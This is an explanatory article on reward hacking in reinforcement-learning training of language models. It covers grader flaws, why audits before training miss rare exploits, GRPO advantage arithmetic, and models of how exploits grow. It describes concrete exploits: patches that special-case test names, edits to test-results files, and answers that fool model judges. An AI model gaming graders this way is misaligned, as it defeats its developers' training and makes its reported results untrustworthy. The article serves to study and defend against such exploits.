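# Exploits in reinforcement-learning environments that appear only after long training

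## Reinforcement learning with automatic graders, and how flaws are checked for before training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For language models, the score usually comes from a grader, which is a program or a second model that evaluates the finished attempt. Graders have flaws that can let a model earn a high score without doing the task, and training then strengthens that behaviour just as it would strengthen an honest solution. This can begin late in a training run, even on a task that passed every check beforehand.

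The underlying problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

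AI developers now train models on large collections of such scored tasks, many of them bought from specialised suppliers. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at suppliers and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI. They give two typical examples: a code repository with a bug and a set of failing tests, and a copy of a spreadsheet program with a table to build and a reference solution for comparison. An environment consists of the task, the files, the tools and the grader. The interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important mark of a good environment.

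### One training step

The model in training, called the policy, can be thought of as a probability distribution over what it might do next, given everything that has happened so far. Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, and the policy makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at each one. On a mathematics problem, a rollout may be one written answer. On a coding task, it is a chain of actions, such as opening a file, editing it and running the tests, that ends when the policy submits its work or reaches a limit. The grader then gives each rollout a reward, often just 1 or 0. The training method uses the rewards to compute each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than some standard of comparison. The update raises the probability of what the policy did in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. The updated policy then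 produces the next batch of rollouts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Even a small experiment involves many rollouts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, generated 76,800 over 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt.

Most experiments on late exploits compute advantages with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward the policy should get. GRPO instead compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the simplest version, every part of a rollout receives the same advantage, so if the policy takes fifty honest actions and then tampers with its own score, all fifty-one actions are reinforced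 equally.

If four of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and the seven failures get about −0.38 each. A lone success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than one success among many, regardless of how the policy achieved it.

If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated that this happens in 44 percent of groups at the common group size of eight, using a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains both successes and failures.

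A grader flaw that no rollout triggers has no effect on training, however serious it is, and so leaves no trace in the training record. But on a prompt that the policy otherwise always fails, the first rollout to trigger the flaw gets a higher reward than the rest of its group, so it receives all of the positive advantage.

### Flaws that exist and flaws that a policy uses

An exploit is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the grader or the environment rather than by doing the task as intended. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the grader tests it only on the list 3, 9, 4. A function that always returns 9 will pass. A policy's use of exploits is usually called reward hacking, whether or not training has reinforced them yet.

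Real cases look similar. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to cheat on bug-fixing tasks taken from open-source projects. One of its patches applied the required security settings only to the file names that appeared in the test. Another checked whether either of two test functions was running and changed its behavior only then. A model asked to cheat may still write a correct fix, so Rajan ran each passing patch beside the project's own accepted repair and counted it as an exploit only if the two behaved differently. Of 14 tasks where the model passed the tests, three had been passed only with the correct fix.

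The flaw can be outside the grader's code. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also lists prompts that leak the answer, and multiple-choice questions, where a policy can earn reward by guessing.

A grader can have a serious flaw that a policy rarely exploits during training. Lyu and colleagues studied language models that judge mathematics answers, and found that one accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as correct on 63 percent of problems. This is the judge's false-positive rate for the exploit, and it describes only the grader. The policy's propensity is the probability that it produces the exploit in a single rollout. Before training, Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 of their policy's answers for 14 known families of exploit, including the lone brace, and found 19 instances in total. When they trained the policy against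 this judge for 300 steps, it produced five lone-brace answers in 76,800 rollouts, and the exploit never became common.

### What a check before training consists of

A pre-use audit is any check for exploits in an environment before a policy trains on it. It can involve four activities that measure different things.

An auditor can look for flaws by reading the grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist for designers of agent benchmarks, whose scoring code works much like that of training environments. Reviewers using it ask of each input the scoring code reads, "what if the agent controlled this?" Scanning software can find the cruder mistakes, such as scoring code that executes text supplied by the agent. Because reading the grader doesn't require running a policy, it can reveal flaws that no existing model has come close to finding,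 but it can't show how often a policy would exploit them.

A more mechanical check is to feed the grader bad answers. The simplest version uses a null agent, which submits nothing. If it scores above zero on a task, that task's grader is faulty. Lyu and colleagues gave each judge a fixed set of worthless strings on 471 problems and counted how many it accepted. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, altered reference solutions in ways known to preserve or destroy their correctness and checked whether the grader's verdict changed accordingly. Such tests are limited to the bad answers that the tester thinks of. When the Gaia2 team used an early version of its grader for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its answers until the judging model passed them by mistake. Small changes to a correct solution are unlikely to produce such an answer.

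Sampling is closer to what happens in training. The auditor runs an existing model on the tasks, ideally the policy about to be trained, and inspects the rollouts that earned reward. Only this one of the four activities measures propensity. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5 percent of what a full training run would later generate. A sample of that size will probably miss an exploit that occurs once in 20,000 rollouts. The calculation is in the next section.

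Finally, the auditor can tell a capable model to obtain the reward without doing the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the attacking model may read the grader's code and a second model repairs whatever the attacker exploits. The attack then starts again on the repaired version, until the attacker finds nothing more within its budget or the allotted rounds run out. A clean result therefore shows only that one attacker found nothing more within one budget. Rajan's results differed greatly between attackers. On the same 49 tasks, with the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4 percent and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 57.8 percent, averaged over three attempts. Even when an agent told to cheat proves that an exploit is possible, its success is little evidence of how soon a policy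 told to fix a bug will try the same exploit.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions automated review of all environments before and during training runs. Exploits that appear late are hard to catch in reviews done before training.

### Rare behaviour and unreached situations

A sample of rollouts can show no exploit for two reasons. The behaviour may simply be rare. For example, a policy could answer "{" to any mathematics problem at the very start of every rollout, but it almost never does. Or the flaw may lie in a situation that the policy is not yet skilled enough to reach. No sample would then reveal the policy's inclination to exploit the flaw, even if it were strong.

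An invented example illustrates the difference. A prompt asks the policy to repair a large program that no longer compiles and also contains a subtle bug. Getting it to compile is a long job that requires fixing dozens of errors. Once the program compiles, the build system runs the tests and writes a results file into the policy's working folder, listing each test as passed or failed. The file carries a serial number, which the build system also records on a machine the policy can't access. The grader checks the serial number against that record and gives a reward of 1 if the file lists every test as passed, but it does not check whether the list has been changed. A policy that has got the program to compile but hasn't found the bug can change "failed" to "passed" in the file and receive the full reward. Wang and colleagues call this type of flaw "trusting untrusted output", and it was among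 the most common causes of working exploits in the benchmarks they attacked.

Suppose that the starting policy gets the program to compile in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, and that it tampers with the results file in 1 of every 20 rollouts where that file exists. The exploit then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of appearing in any one rollout. An audit of 500 rollouts would probably contain no finished build, and so no edited results file. Testing the grader with bad answers would also miss the flaw. An empty submission scores zero because it produces no file, and a results file typed by hand scores zero because it has no valid serial number, so the grader looks sound. An agent told to cheat can demonstrate the exploit only if it is good enough to finish the build. Someone who read the grader looking for this kind of flaw would find it quickly, but could not tell whether the policy would ever exploit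 it.

With further training on this task and many others like it, the policy gets better at clearing compiler errors, as its developers intend, and eventually finishes the build in 600 out of 1,000 rollouts. If it still tampers in 1 in 20 of the rollouts that finish the build, the exploit now occurs in 3 out of 100 rollouts overall, 600 times as often as at the start. This increase can happen even if no rollout has ever earned a reward for tampering.

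Developers deliberately arrange for this sort of growth. One person whom Barber and Denain interviewed recommended mixing in some tasks that the starting policy never solves, because they become learnable after some training. An auditor also learns the least from sampling the starting policy on these tasks.

The policy's tendency to tamper will not stay at 1 in 20 either. Once rollouts with edited files begin to earn reward in groups where other rollouts fail, each update makes the editing more likely. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports such amplification even for behaviour that appeared in well under 1 percent of the starting model's answers. *DeepSeekMath* notes more generally that the policy's outputs differ only slightly from the starting model's early in training, and that the differences grow later. Training therefore changes both of the probabilities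 measured by an audit of the starting policy, the probability of reaching the flaw and the probability of using it once there.

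## Why a rarely sampled exploit passes an audit and later takes over

Suppose a policy has a small probability p of using an exploit when training begins. An audit's chance of finding the exploit depends on p and on how many rollouts the auditor samples. Whether the exploit then spreads during training depends on how strongly an update reinforces a rewarded rollout and on how p grows from one update to the next. Short formulas describe both detection and spread, although those for growth are only a rough guide to real training.

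### The chance of missing a rare exploit

If each rollout contains the exploit with probability p, then n independent rollouts all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very nearly e^(−pn), so the chance of missing the exploit depends only on pn, the expected number of sightings. An audit misses the exploit 5 percent of the time when the expected number is three, and 37 percent of the time when it is one.

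An exploit with a propensity of 0.00001 appears in about one in 100,000 rollouts, so an audit of 10,000 rollouts has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. A large training run can generate 25,000 rollouts in one step, as a run at Xiaomi described in a later section did. That is two and a half times the size of the audit. At that rate, the exploit appears about once every four steps, or about 250 times over 1,000 steps, even if training never makes it more likely.

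The same formula applies to smaller experiments. Each 4,000-answer sample that Lyu and colleagues took would have about an 82 percent chance of missing an exploit that occurs once in 20,000 rollouts. But one of their training runs, with 76,800 rollouts, would contain about four instances on average.

An auditor who finds no exploit can still put an upper limit on p, the chance that a single rollout contains one. The usual limit is the value of p at which n rollouts would all be clean only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean audit of 10,000 rollouts therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that p is below about 0.0003. At that limit, a training run with 25,000 rollouts per step would produce the exploit seven or eight times per step on average. Lowering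 the limit to 0.00001 takes 300,000 clean rollouts, as many as the run produces in twelve steps.

These figures assume that the auditor samples the same mixture of tasks as the training run. In practice, a flaw often affects only a few tasks. Suppose one task in 1,000 has a flaw, and the policy exploits it in 1 percent of rollouts on that task. Averaged over all the tasks, the propensity is again 0.00001. An auditor who takes ten rollouts from every task misses the exploit 90 percent of the time. An auditor who spends the same 10,000 rollouts on 100 randomly chosen tasks, with 100 rollouts each, misses it 94 percent of the time, mostly because the flawed task isn't in the sample.

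The figures also hold only if the auditor recognises every exploit in the sample. An auditor who notices only half of them is about as likely to catch the problem as a perfect auditor who reads half as many rollouts. Training can still reinforce the exploits the auditor misses, because the grader rewards them too.

Repairing the exploits that an audit finds helps less than it may appear to. Suppose that a collection of environments contains 1,000 different exploits, each with a propensity of 0.00001. About one rollout in 100 then contains an exploit. An audit of 10,000 rollouts finds about 100 that contain an exploit, with about 95 distinct exploits among them. After the developers repair all 95, about 905 remain.

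### How strongly one update reinforces a success

In GRPO, let q be the share of a group that earns a reward of 1, with all other rollouts earning 0. The average reward is then q. A rewarded rollout lies 1 − q above the average and an unrewarded one lies q below it, so the variance is q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q², which simplifies to q(1 − q). Dividing a rewarded rollout's distance from the average by the standard deviation gives its advantage:

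(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

An unrewarded rollout gets −√(q/(1 − q)). Mroueh (2025) derives the same expressions in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, with the policy's true success rate on the prompt in place of q.

In a group of 16 with one success, the success gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. With 12 successes, each gets about 0.58. The lone success receives nearly seven times as much reinforcement. Its advantage also increases with the size of the group, since one success among G rollouts gets √(G − 1), which is 7.9 for a group of 64. (Some training software uses a slightly larger estimate of the standard deviation. In the groups of eight that Lyu and colleagues used, this lowers every advantage by about 6 percent.)

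This is why training reinforces exploits more strongly on hard prompts. On a prompt that the policy almost never solves, an exploit is likely to be the only success in its group, and it gets the full 3.9. On a prompt that the policy solves about 70 percent of the time, the same exploit joins about 11 honest successes, and each success gets 0.58. If the other 15 rollouts all succeed honestly, every reward is the same and the exploit gets 0.

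Lyu and colleagues calculated these advantages for real graders. In the first ten training steps, the exploitable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers on hard problems and 61 to 67 percent on easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones. In their experiments, exploits became common only on the hard problems.

Many exploits fool the grader only some of the time, which makes task difficulty matter even more. If the grader accepts the exploit with probability f and the policy's other answers with probability q, the exploit's average advantage is roughly (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)), which is positive only when f exceeds q. For an exploit that works 30 percent of the time, the average advantage is about +1.1 on a task where the grader accepts 5 percent of other answers, so training reinforces the exploit. On a task where the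 grader accepts 75 percent, the average advantage is about −1.0, and training suppresses the exploit even though it sometimes earns reward.

For a rare exploit, what matters is how strongly GRPO reinforces it each time it appears, not the total weight of the prompt. GRPO is commonly described as neglecting hard prompts, and this is true of the total weight. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) shows that a prompt's weight in the update is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the success rate, so it is greatest when half of the rollouts succeed. In a group of 16, the positive advantages add up to 8 when eight rollouts succeed and to only 3.9 when one does. A prompt with a single success therefore moves the policy less, but that success gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each of the eight.

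Heckel and colleagues tested several weightings that increase learning from hard prompts. One gives each success an advantage of (1 − q)/q, where q is the fraction of attempts at the prompt that succeed, so a single success in 16 attempts gets an advantage of 15. On a task of building equations from given numbers, this weighting raised the final success rate from about 0.74 to 0.8. Because the weights depend only on the rewards, a single rewarded exploit in 16 attempts would get the same advantage as a single correct answer, nearly four times what GRPO would give it.

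One occurrence of the exploit may not raise p by much, even if its advantage is large. An appendix to *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when a group contains only one success, the positive part of the update comes from that rollout alone, so no averaging reduces the noise. The update reinforces everything in the rollout, including incidental phrasing and irrelevant actions. Successes that use the same exploit share little else, so the incidental features tend to average out over repeated occurrences.

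### How a small probability grows

The simplest model of how an exploit's probability grows has one prompt and two options. The policy either uses the exploit, with probability p and a reward of 1, or does something else, with a reward of 0. The policy stores p as a logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number. A logit of 0 means a probability of one half, and a logit of −11.5 means a probability of about 0.00001. While p is small, adding 2.3 to the logit multiplies p by about ten.

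Plain policy gradient changes the logit in proportion to how much the expected reward would rise if the logit rose. The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). With a learning rate η, the logit therefore grows at the rate

dz/dt = ηp(1 − p)

A change in z produces a change in p that is again smaller by the factor p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = ηp²(1 − p)² ≈ ηp² when p is small

While the probability p of sampling an exploit is small, it grows slowly for two reasons. The policy must sample the exploit before an update can reinforce it, which happens with probability p. When an update does reinforce it, a given shift in the logit changes p only slightly, roughly in proportion to p.

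Under this law 1/p falls at the constant rate η, so an exploit that starts at p₀ takes over after about 1/(ηp₀). One that starts out ten times rarer takes ten times as long. The exploit is still rare for nearly all of that time. The first tenfold increase, say from 0.00001 to 0.0001, takes 90 percent of it. A plot of the exploit's frequency therefore looks flat for most of the run and then jumps, although the same rule applies throughout.

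If the optimizer moves the logit at a steady rate c, however rare the exploit is, then dp/dt is approximately cp and the exploit's probability p grows exponentially. Every tenfold increase takes the same time, and the time to takeover from a starting probability p₀ is about ln(1/p₀)/c. Rarity therefore makes little difference to that time. An exploit that starts at 0.00001 takes only two and a half times as long as one that starts at 0.01.

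GRPO falls between these two laws. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) derived the quantity that each of several training methods increases. Plain policy gradient increases the success probability itself, while GRPO with very large groups increases the arcsine of the square root of that probability. In the single-logit model, this makes GRPO's takeover time proportional to 1/√p₀.

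The table shows how many training steps rarer exploits take to reach 50 percent in each of the three cases. In all three, an exploit that starts at 1 percent is assumed to take 20 steps.

| Starting probability | Plain policy gradient | GRPO with very large groups | Steady movement of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 187 | 64 | 30 |
| 0.01% | about 1,850 | 203 | 40 |
| 0.001% | about 18,500 | about 640 | 50 |

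Depending on how the optimizer behaves, an exploit that starts at 0.001 percent is either out of reach of any ordinary run or only 30 steps behind one that starts at 1 percent.

The middle column doesn't apply to a rare exploit, because real groups are much too small. When p is far below 1/G, a group almost always contains at most one instance of the exploit. On an otherwise unsolved prompt, a lone instance has an advantage of √(G − 1), however small p is. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups implies that GRPO then acts like plain policy gradient multiplied by √(G − 1). With groups of 16, the exploit grows 3.9 times as fast, but the time it takes still scales as 1/p₀.

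Other choices bring training closer to the steady case. Davis and Recht note that a version of GRPO that divides by the variance instead of the usual standard deviation increases approximately the log-odds of success, which is the logit. Rejection sampling, in which developers sample until they have a fixed number of successes and then train on those, increases the logarithm of p and so also moves a low logit at a steady rate. The number of updates before takeover therefore grows with log(1/p₀), but each success takes 1/p rollouts on average, so the number of rollouts still grows with 1/p₀.

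The optimizer also affects how fast the exploit's logit moves. Most language-model training uses Adam or a related optimizer, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. If only the exploit produced gradients, this division would cancel much of the effect of a small p, and the logit would move at a nearly steady rate. In a real run, ordinary tasks produce most of the gradients and largely determine the running measure, so the division cancels the effect only partially at best.

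Published analyses of policy gradient support the 1/p₀ law for the plain algorithm. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies policies that store one logit for each action. The gradient for an action's logit is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With a reward of 1 for the exploit and an average of p, this is the p(1 − p) used above. The paper's upper bound on convergence time scales as one over the square of the best action's lowest probability. This is weaker than the single-logit result because the proof treats the probability as if it stayed at its lowest value throughout, when in fact it grows.

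In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) use the 1/p₀ relation, under which the time an action needs to approach certainty is proportional to the inverse of its current probability. They constructed a chain of situations in which the best action in one situation helps only after the policy has learned the right action in earlier ones. Until then, training pushes the best action's probability down. A longer wait lowers the probability further and lengthens the recovery, so delays compound along the chain until convergence takes exponentially long or worse. They designed the chain to be as difficult as possible, and few real tasks will resemble it, but it shows that an exploit can become rarer for a long time before the policy can benefit from it.

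They contrast this with natural policy gradient, a variant that underlies PPO and converges much faster. In that variant, an action's logit moves in proportion to its advantage, without also being scaled by the action's probability. This corresponds to the steady case in the table.

The experiments described in later sections do not settle which law holds in practice. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, while Prime Intellect found a roughly logarithmic relation for behaviour that started above about 1 percent.

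### What the single-logit model leaves out

A language model uses the same parameters on every prompt, so an update on one task changes what the policy does on others. An exploit that is common on one flawed task can therefore spread to tasks where it was very rare, much sooner than its starting probability there would suggest. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built this kind of spillover between prompts into a simulator of training. They also found that the onset of reward hacking depended on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of rollouts, as well as the policy's initial rate of hacking.

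When PPO or GRPO reuses a batch for several updates, clipping slows growth by ending reinforcement of a token in a rewarded rollout once its probability has risen by a set factor, often 1.2. If an exploit depended on one rare token, growth by that factor per batch would take about 59 batches to raise its probability from 0.00001 to one half. If the exploit instead consisted of five choices, each with a starting probability of one in ten, it would start at the same overall probability, but all five could grow by a factor of 1.2 at once. The exploit's probability would then grow by a factor of about 2.5 per batch and reach one half in about 12 batches. An update can overshoot the clipping limit, and the limit has no effect when each batch is used for only one update.

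Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's score as its behaviour moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model training started from. Mroueh analysed GRPO with this penalty, assuming exact updates and no clipping, and proved that the success probability settles above the reference model's. On that analysis, the penalty can limit how far an exploit spreads but does not stop training from amplifying it. Some developers, including Lyu and colleagues, leave the penalty out.

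The most important omission is competition from honest solutions. Suppose an honest solution and an exploit both earn a reward of 1 on the same prompt. Under plain policy gradient, each one's logit grows in proportion to its own probability, as *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) points out for rewarded actions in general. If the honest solution is 1,000 times as common, its logit grows 1,000 times as fast, and the exploit becomes rarer relative to the honest solution even though it earns full reward every time.

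An exploit that earns slightly more than the honest solution can still stay rare for a long time before it takes over. Mei and colleagues simulated three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5 percent probability and the second-best at 1 percent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped those starting values, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. The best action became less likely before it recovered. If the 0.9 stands for honest work that satisfies most of the grader's checks and the 1.0 for an exploit that satisfies all of them, the exploit would have seemed to be disappearing for thousands of updates before it took over.

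### Does training find new behaviour or reweight old behaviour?

Competition of this kind is the basis of a general argument that rare exploits should often disappear. In 2025 Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly reweights answers the starting model already produces, rather than giving it new reasoning ability. Researchers in this debate measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence for this view. A trained model does better than its starting model on a single attempt, but may do worse when both have a great many attempts. Training seems to concentrate the policy on its usual solutions and lose some of the rare ones.

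Plyusov and colleagues offer an explanation. They calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare kind of success. If μ is the total probability of success and τ the probability of the rare kind, then for a group of N rollouts the answer is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that no rollout contains the rare kind. The other two subtract the groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because those change nothing. With μ at one half, τ at 1 percent and groups of eight, the result is 92 percent, so in nearly all groups the update reinforces the common solutions and can take probability away from the rare one. Groups of two give only 49 percent, because in half of them both rollouts succeed or both fail. Very large groups also give a low figure, because they nearly always contain the rare kind. Typical group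 sizes fall between these extremes, where the figure is high.

In a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, Plyusov and colleagues found that the total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of it ended up on a small subset of the correct actions. Their experiments with language models were consistent with this. On a set of competition mathematics problems, training with groups of eight gave a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@256 than training with groups of two.

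The update rule reinforces a rewarded exploit just as it reinforces a correct solution. If the policy already solves a prompt fairly often, a rare exploit should tend to fade, as a rare correct solution would. But when the policy never solves a prompt legitimately, no common solution crowds out the exploit, and any group of samples that changes the policy does so because it contains an exploit.

Methods that preserve rare solutions should also preserve rare exploits. Plyusov and colleagues' method gives less weight to groups with many successes. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@256 across mathematics tests from 64.1 to 70.3. Mei and colleagues proved that a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied holds every action's probability above some minimum. Both techniques work the same way whether the rare behaviour is an honest solution or an exploit.

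Other researchers think that training can go beyond reweighting if it lasts long enough. Plyusov and colleagues acknowledge studies in which prolonged or carefully scaled training extended what a model could solve, and regard the question as open. ProRL (2025) is the best-known work on prolonged training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that each side describes a different stage of the same process. Training first reinforces actions that are already likely, even if better ones exist, and the policy narrows. Once the likely actions have converged, further updates may reach the unlikely ones. In the paper's toy example of three actions, the probability of one action first rises and then falls. Mei and colleagues' slow simulation followed a similar course.

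For exploits, the second stage occurs only if the rare behaviour earns more reward than the policy's current behaviour. If the policy solves a prompt honestly every time and gets full reward, all samples in each group receive the same reward, and further training on that prompt does not reinforce the exploit. A late takeover requires prompts on which honest progress has stalled short of full reward, and an exploit that has not become too rare to be sampled in the meantime.

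Before each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a small policy to produce two exploits occasionally. The judge accepted the rarer exploit more often, but the more common one spread first in all four runs. In three runs, the rarer exploit later replaced it. In the fourth, the rarer exploit had already disappeared from the policy's answers, and the more common one remained dominant to the end. These runs show that an initially rare exploit can either take over or disappear, but four runs with a small policy cannot establish how often each outcome occurs at full scale.

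Part of the dispute comes from the same sampling problem that auditors face. If a starting model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, the rule of three shows only that its success rate is below about 1.2 percent. If the trained model then solves the problem, researchers may count the ability as new, even if the starting model would have succeeded once in a few hundred attempts. A training run with 25,000 rollouts per step produces 25 million rollouts in 1,000 steps, so it can find and reinforce far rarer behaviour. Davis and Recht stress that no form of policy gradient can learn from successes that never occur. An exploit too rare to be sampled in an entire run has to become more likely for some other reason before training can reinforce it directly.

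Ordinary learning can make a rare exploit more common if the exploit's steps are also useful for honest work. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time solves the whole problem in about 0.24 percent of attempts. If training on single steps raises each rate to 70 percent, the model solves the whole problem in about 17 percent of attempts, 69 times as often, without having trained on the whole problem. The results-file exploit in the previous section became more common in the same way.

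## Flaws in situations that only a trained policy reaches

A flaw that lies beyond a stretch of honest work becomes easier to reach as the policy gets better at that work. The chance that a rollout earns reward from such a flaw is the product of three probabilities:

exposure = r × a × f

Here r is the arrival rate, the probability that a rollout reaches the situation where the flaw matters. In that situation, the policy takes the exploiting action with probability a. The grader then accepts the result with probability f, its false-positive rate for that exploit.

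The policy's propensity to exploit the flaw is r × a, where r is the probability that it reaches the situation and a is the probability that it exploits the flaw once there. Ordinary sampling of short-lived or failed rollouts reveals little about either factor alone. The distinction matters because developers train the policy largely to raise r. To measure a separately, an auditor has to start rollouts from the late situation itself, such as a finished build.

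### How skill raises the arrival rate

The program from the first section does not compile. Suppose that getting it to compile takes 30 actions, all of which must succeed. If each action succeeds with probability 0.90, the policy finishes the build in about 4 percent of its rollouts (0.90^30). If training raises that probability to 0.98, the policy finishes the build in about 55 percent.

Now suppose the policy edits the results file once per thousand arrivals and the grader always accepts the edited file. The exploit earns reward in about 4 of every 100,000 rollouts at the start and about 55 of every 100,000 later. As before, the increase requires no reward for cheating. An audit of 10,000 rollouts would miss the exploit about 65 percent of the time with the starting policy, but less than 1 percent with the later one.

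The effect grows quickly with the length of the honest stretch.

| Actions that must all succeed | Arrival rate at 0.90 per action | Arrival rate at 0.98 per action | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 2.3-fold |
| 30 | 4.2% | 55% | 13-fold |
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% | 5,000-fold |

Real tasks are less uniform than this. If the policy's reliability per action is 0.98 on half of the tasks and 0.82 on the other half, the average is still 0.90, but the policy already finishes 27 percent of the builds, nearly all of them on the easier tasks. An audit would then turn up plenty of finished builds. Policies also recover from mistakes, so one failed action doesn't necessarily end the attempt.

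A higher arrival rate also speeds up reinforcement. In the single-logit model of the previous section, let the logit control a, the choice on arrival, and suppose that nothing except the exploit earns reward. The expected reward is then r × a × f, and plain policy gradient gives

da/dt ≈ ηrfa² when a is small

If f and the arrival rate r stay fixed, an exploit takes over from a starting value a₀ in about 1/(ηrfa₀) steps. An exploit that would need 1,300 steps at an arrival rate of 4 percent would therefore need about 100 at 55 percent. Rewarding the exploit also reinforces the thirty legitimate actions before it, which raises r further.

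As long as no rollout on the broken program earns reward, the policy must learn from other tasks or from partial credit how to clear compiler errors. The tasks most at risk therefore have a first part that the policy can learn and a last part that it can't, so the policy often reaches the last part but rarely completes it honestly.

Skill may also lower a. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on standard and hard versions of the same tasks, with the same exploits available in both. A successful honest attempt took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. All 13 models exploited the hard version more often. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from zero to 1.8 percent, an increase too small to be statistically significant by itself. If difficulty encourages cheating, a policy that has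 learned to do the work easily should cheat less often when it reaches the flaw. Better training on a fixed task can therefore raise r and lower a, and the exploit becomes more common only if r rises by a larger factor than a falls.

### Early experiments with games and simulations

The best-known exploit that appeared only after agents had developed other skills comes from hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play the game in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 point while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. Neither team earned anything for handling objects.

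After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Within about 10 million more episodes, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

At about 380 million episodes, after the stage that Baker and colleagues had expected to be the last, the seekers began to exploit the simulator's physics. An agent could push itself along even when it was not touching the ground, so a seeker could climb a locked ramp onto a box, grip the box, and "surf" it to the hiders' fort. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building the fort.

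The physics had allowed surfing since the first episode, but the seekers had little to gain from it while they could still bring a ramp to the fort. The hiders' defence made surfing worthwhile, and it appeared only about a third of the way through the training that preceded surfing. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, acknowledged that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies.

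In a comparison of batch sizes, the default configuration needed 132.3 million episodes to reach the ramp defence, while runs with batches an eighth or a quarter as large never reached it. A pilot run with less compute may likewise miss situations that the full run will reach.

The analogy with language models is limited because each team kept changing the problem that the other faced, whereas a policy that repairs software usually has no opponent. The episode counts also mark only when a strategy became visible, so they do not show whether it arose late or was a rare behaviour that had been possible all along and slowly became more common. Some classic cases lack even this timing. OpenAI did not report when its boat-racing program started to circle the lagoon, so that example is not evidence that the exploit appeared late.

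Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how reward exploitation depends on an agent's capability. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-sugar control, then scored the agents on the intended rewards. For five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents did worse on the intended reward, and in four of those five cases the drop was abrupt.

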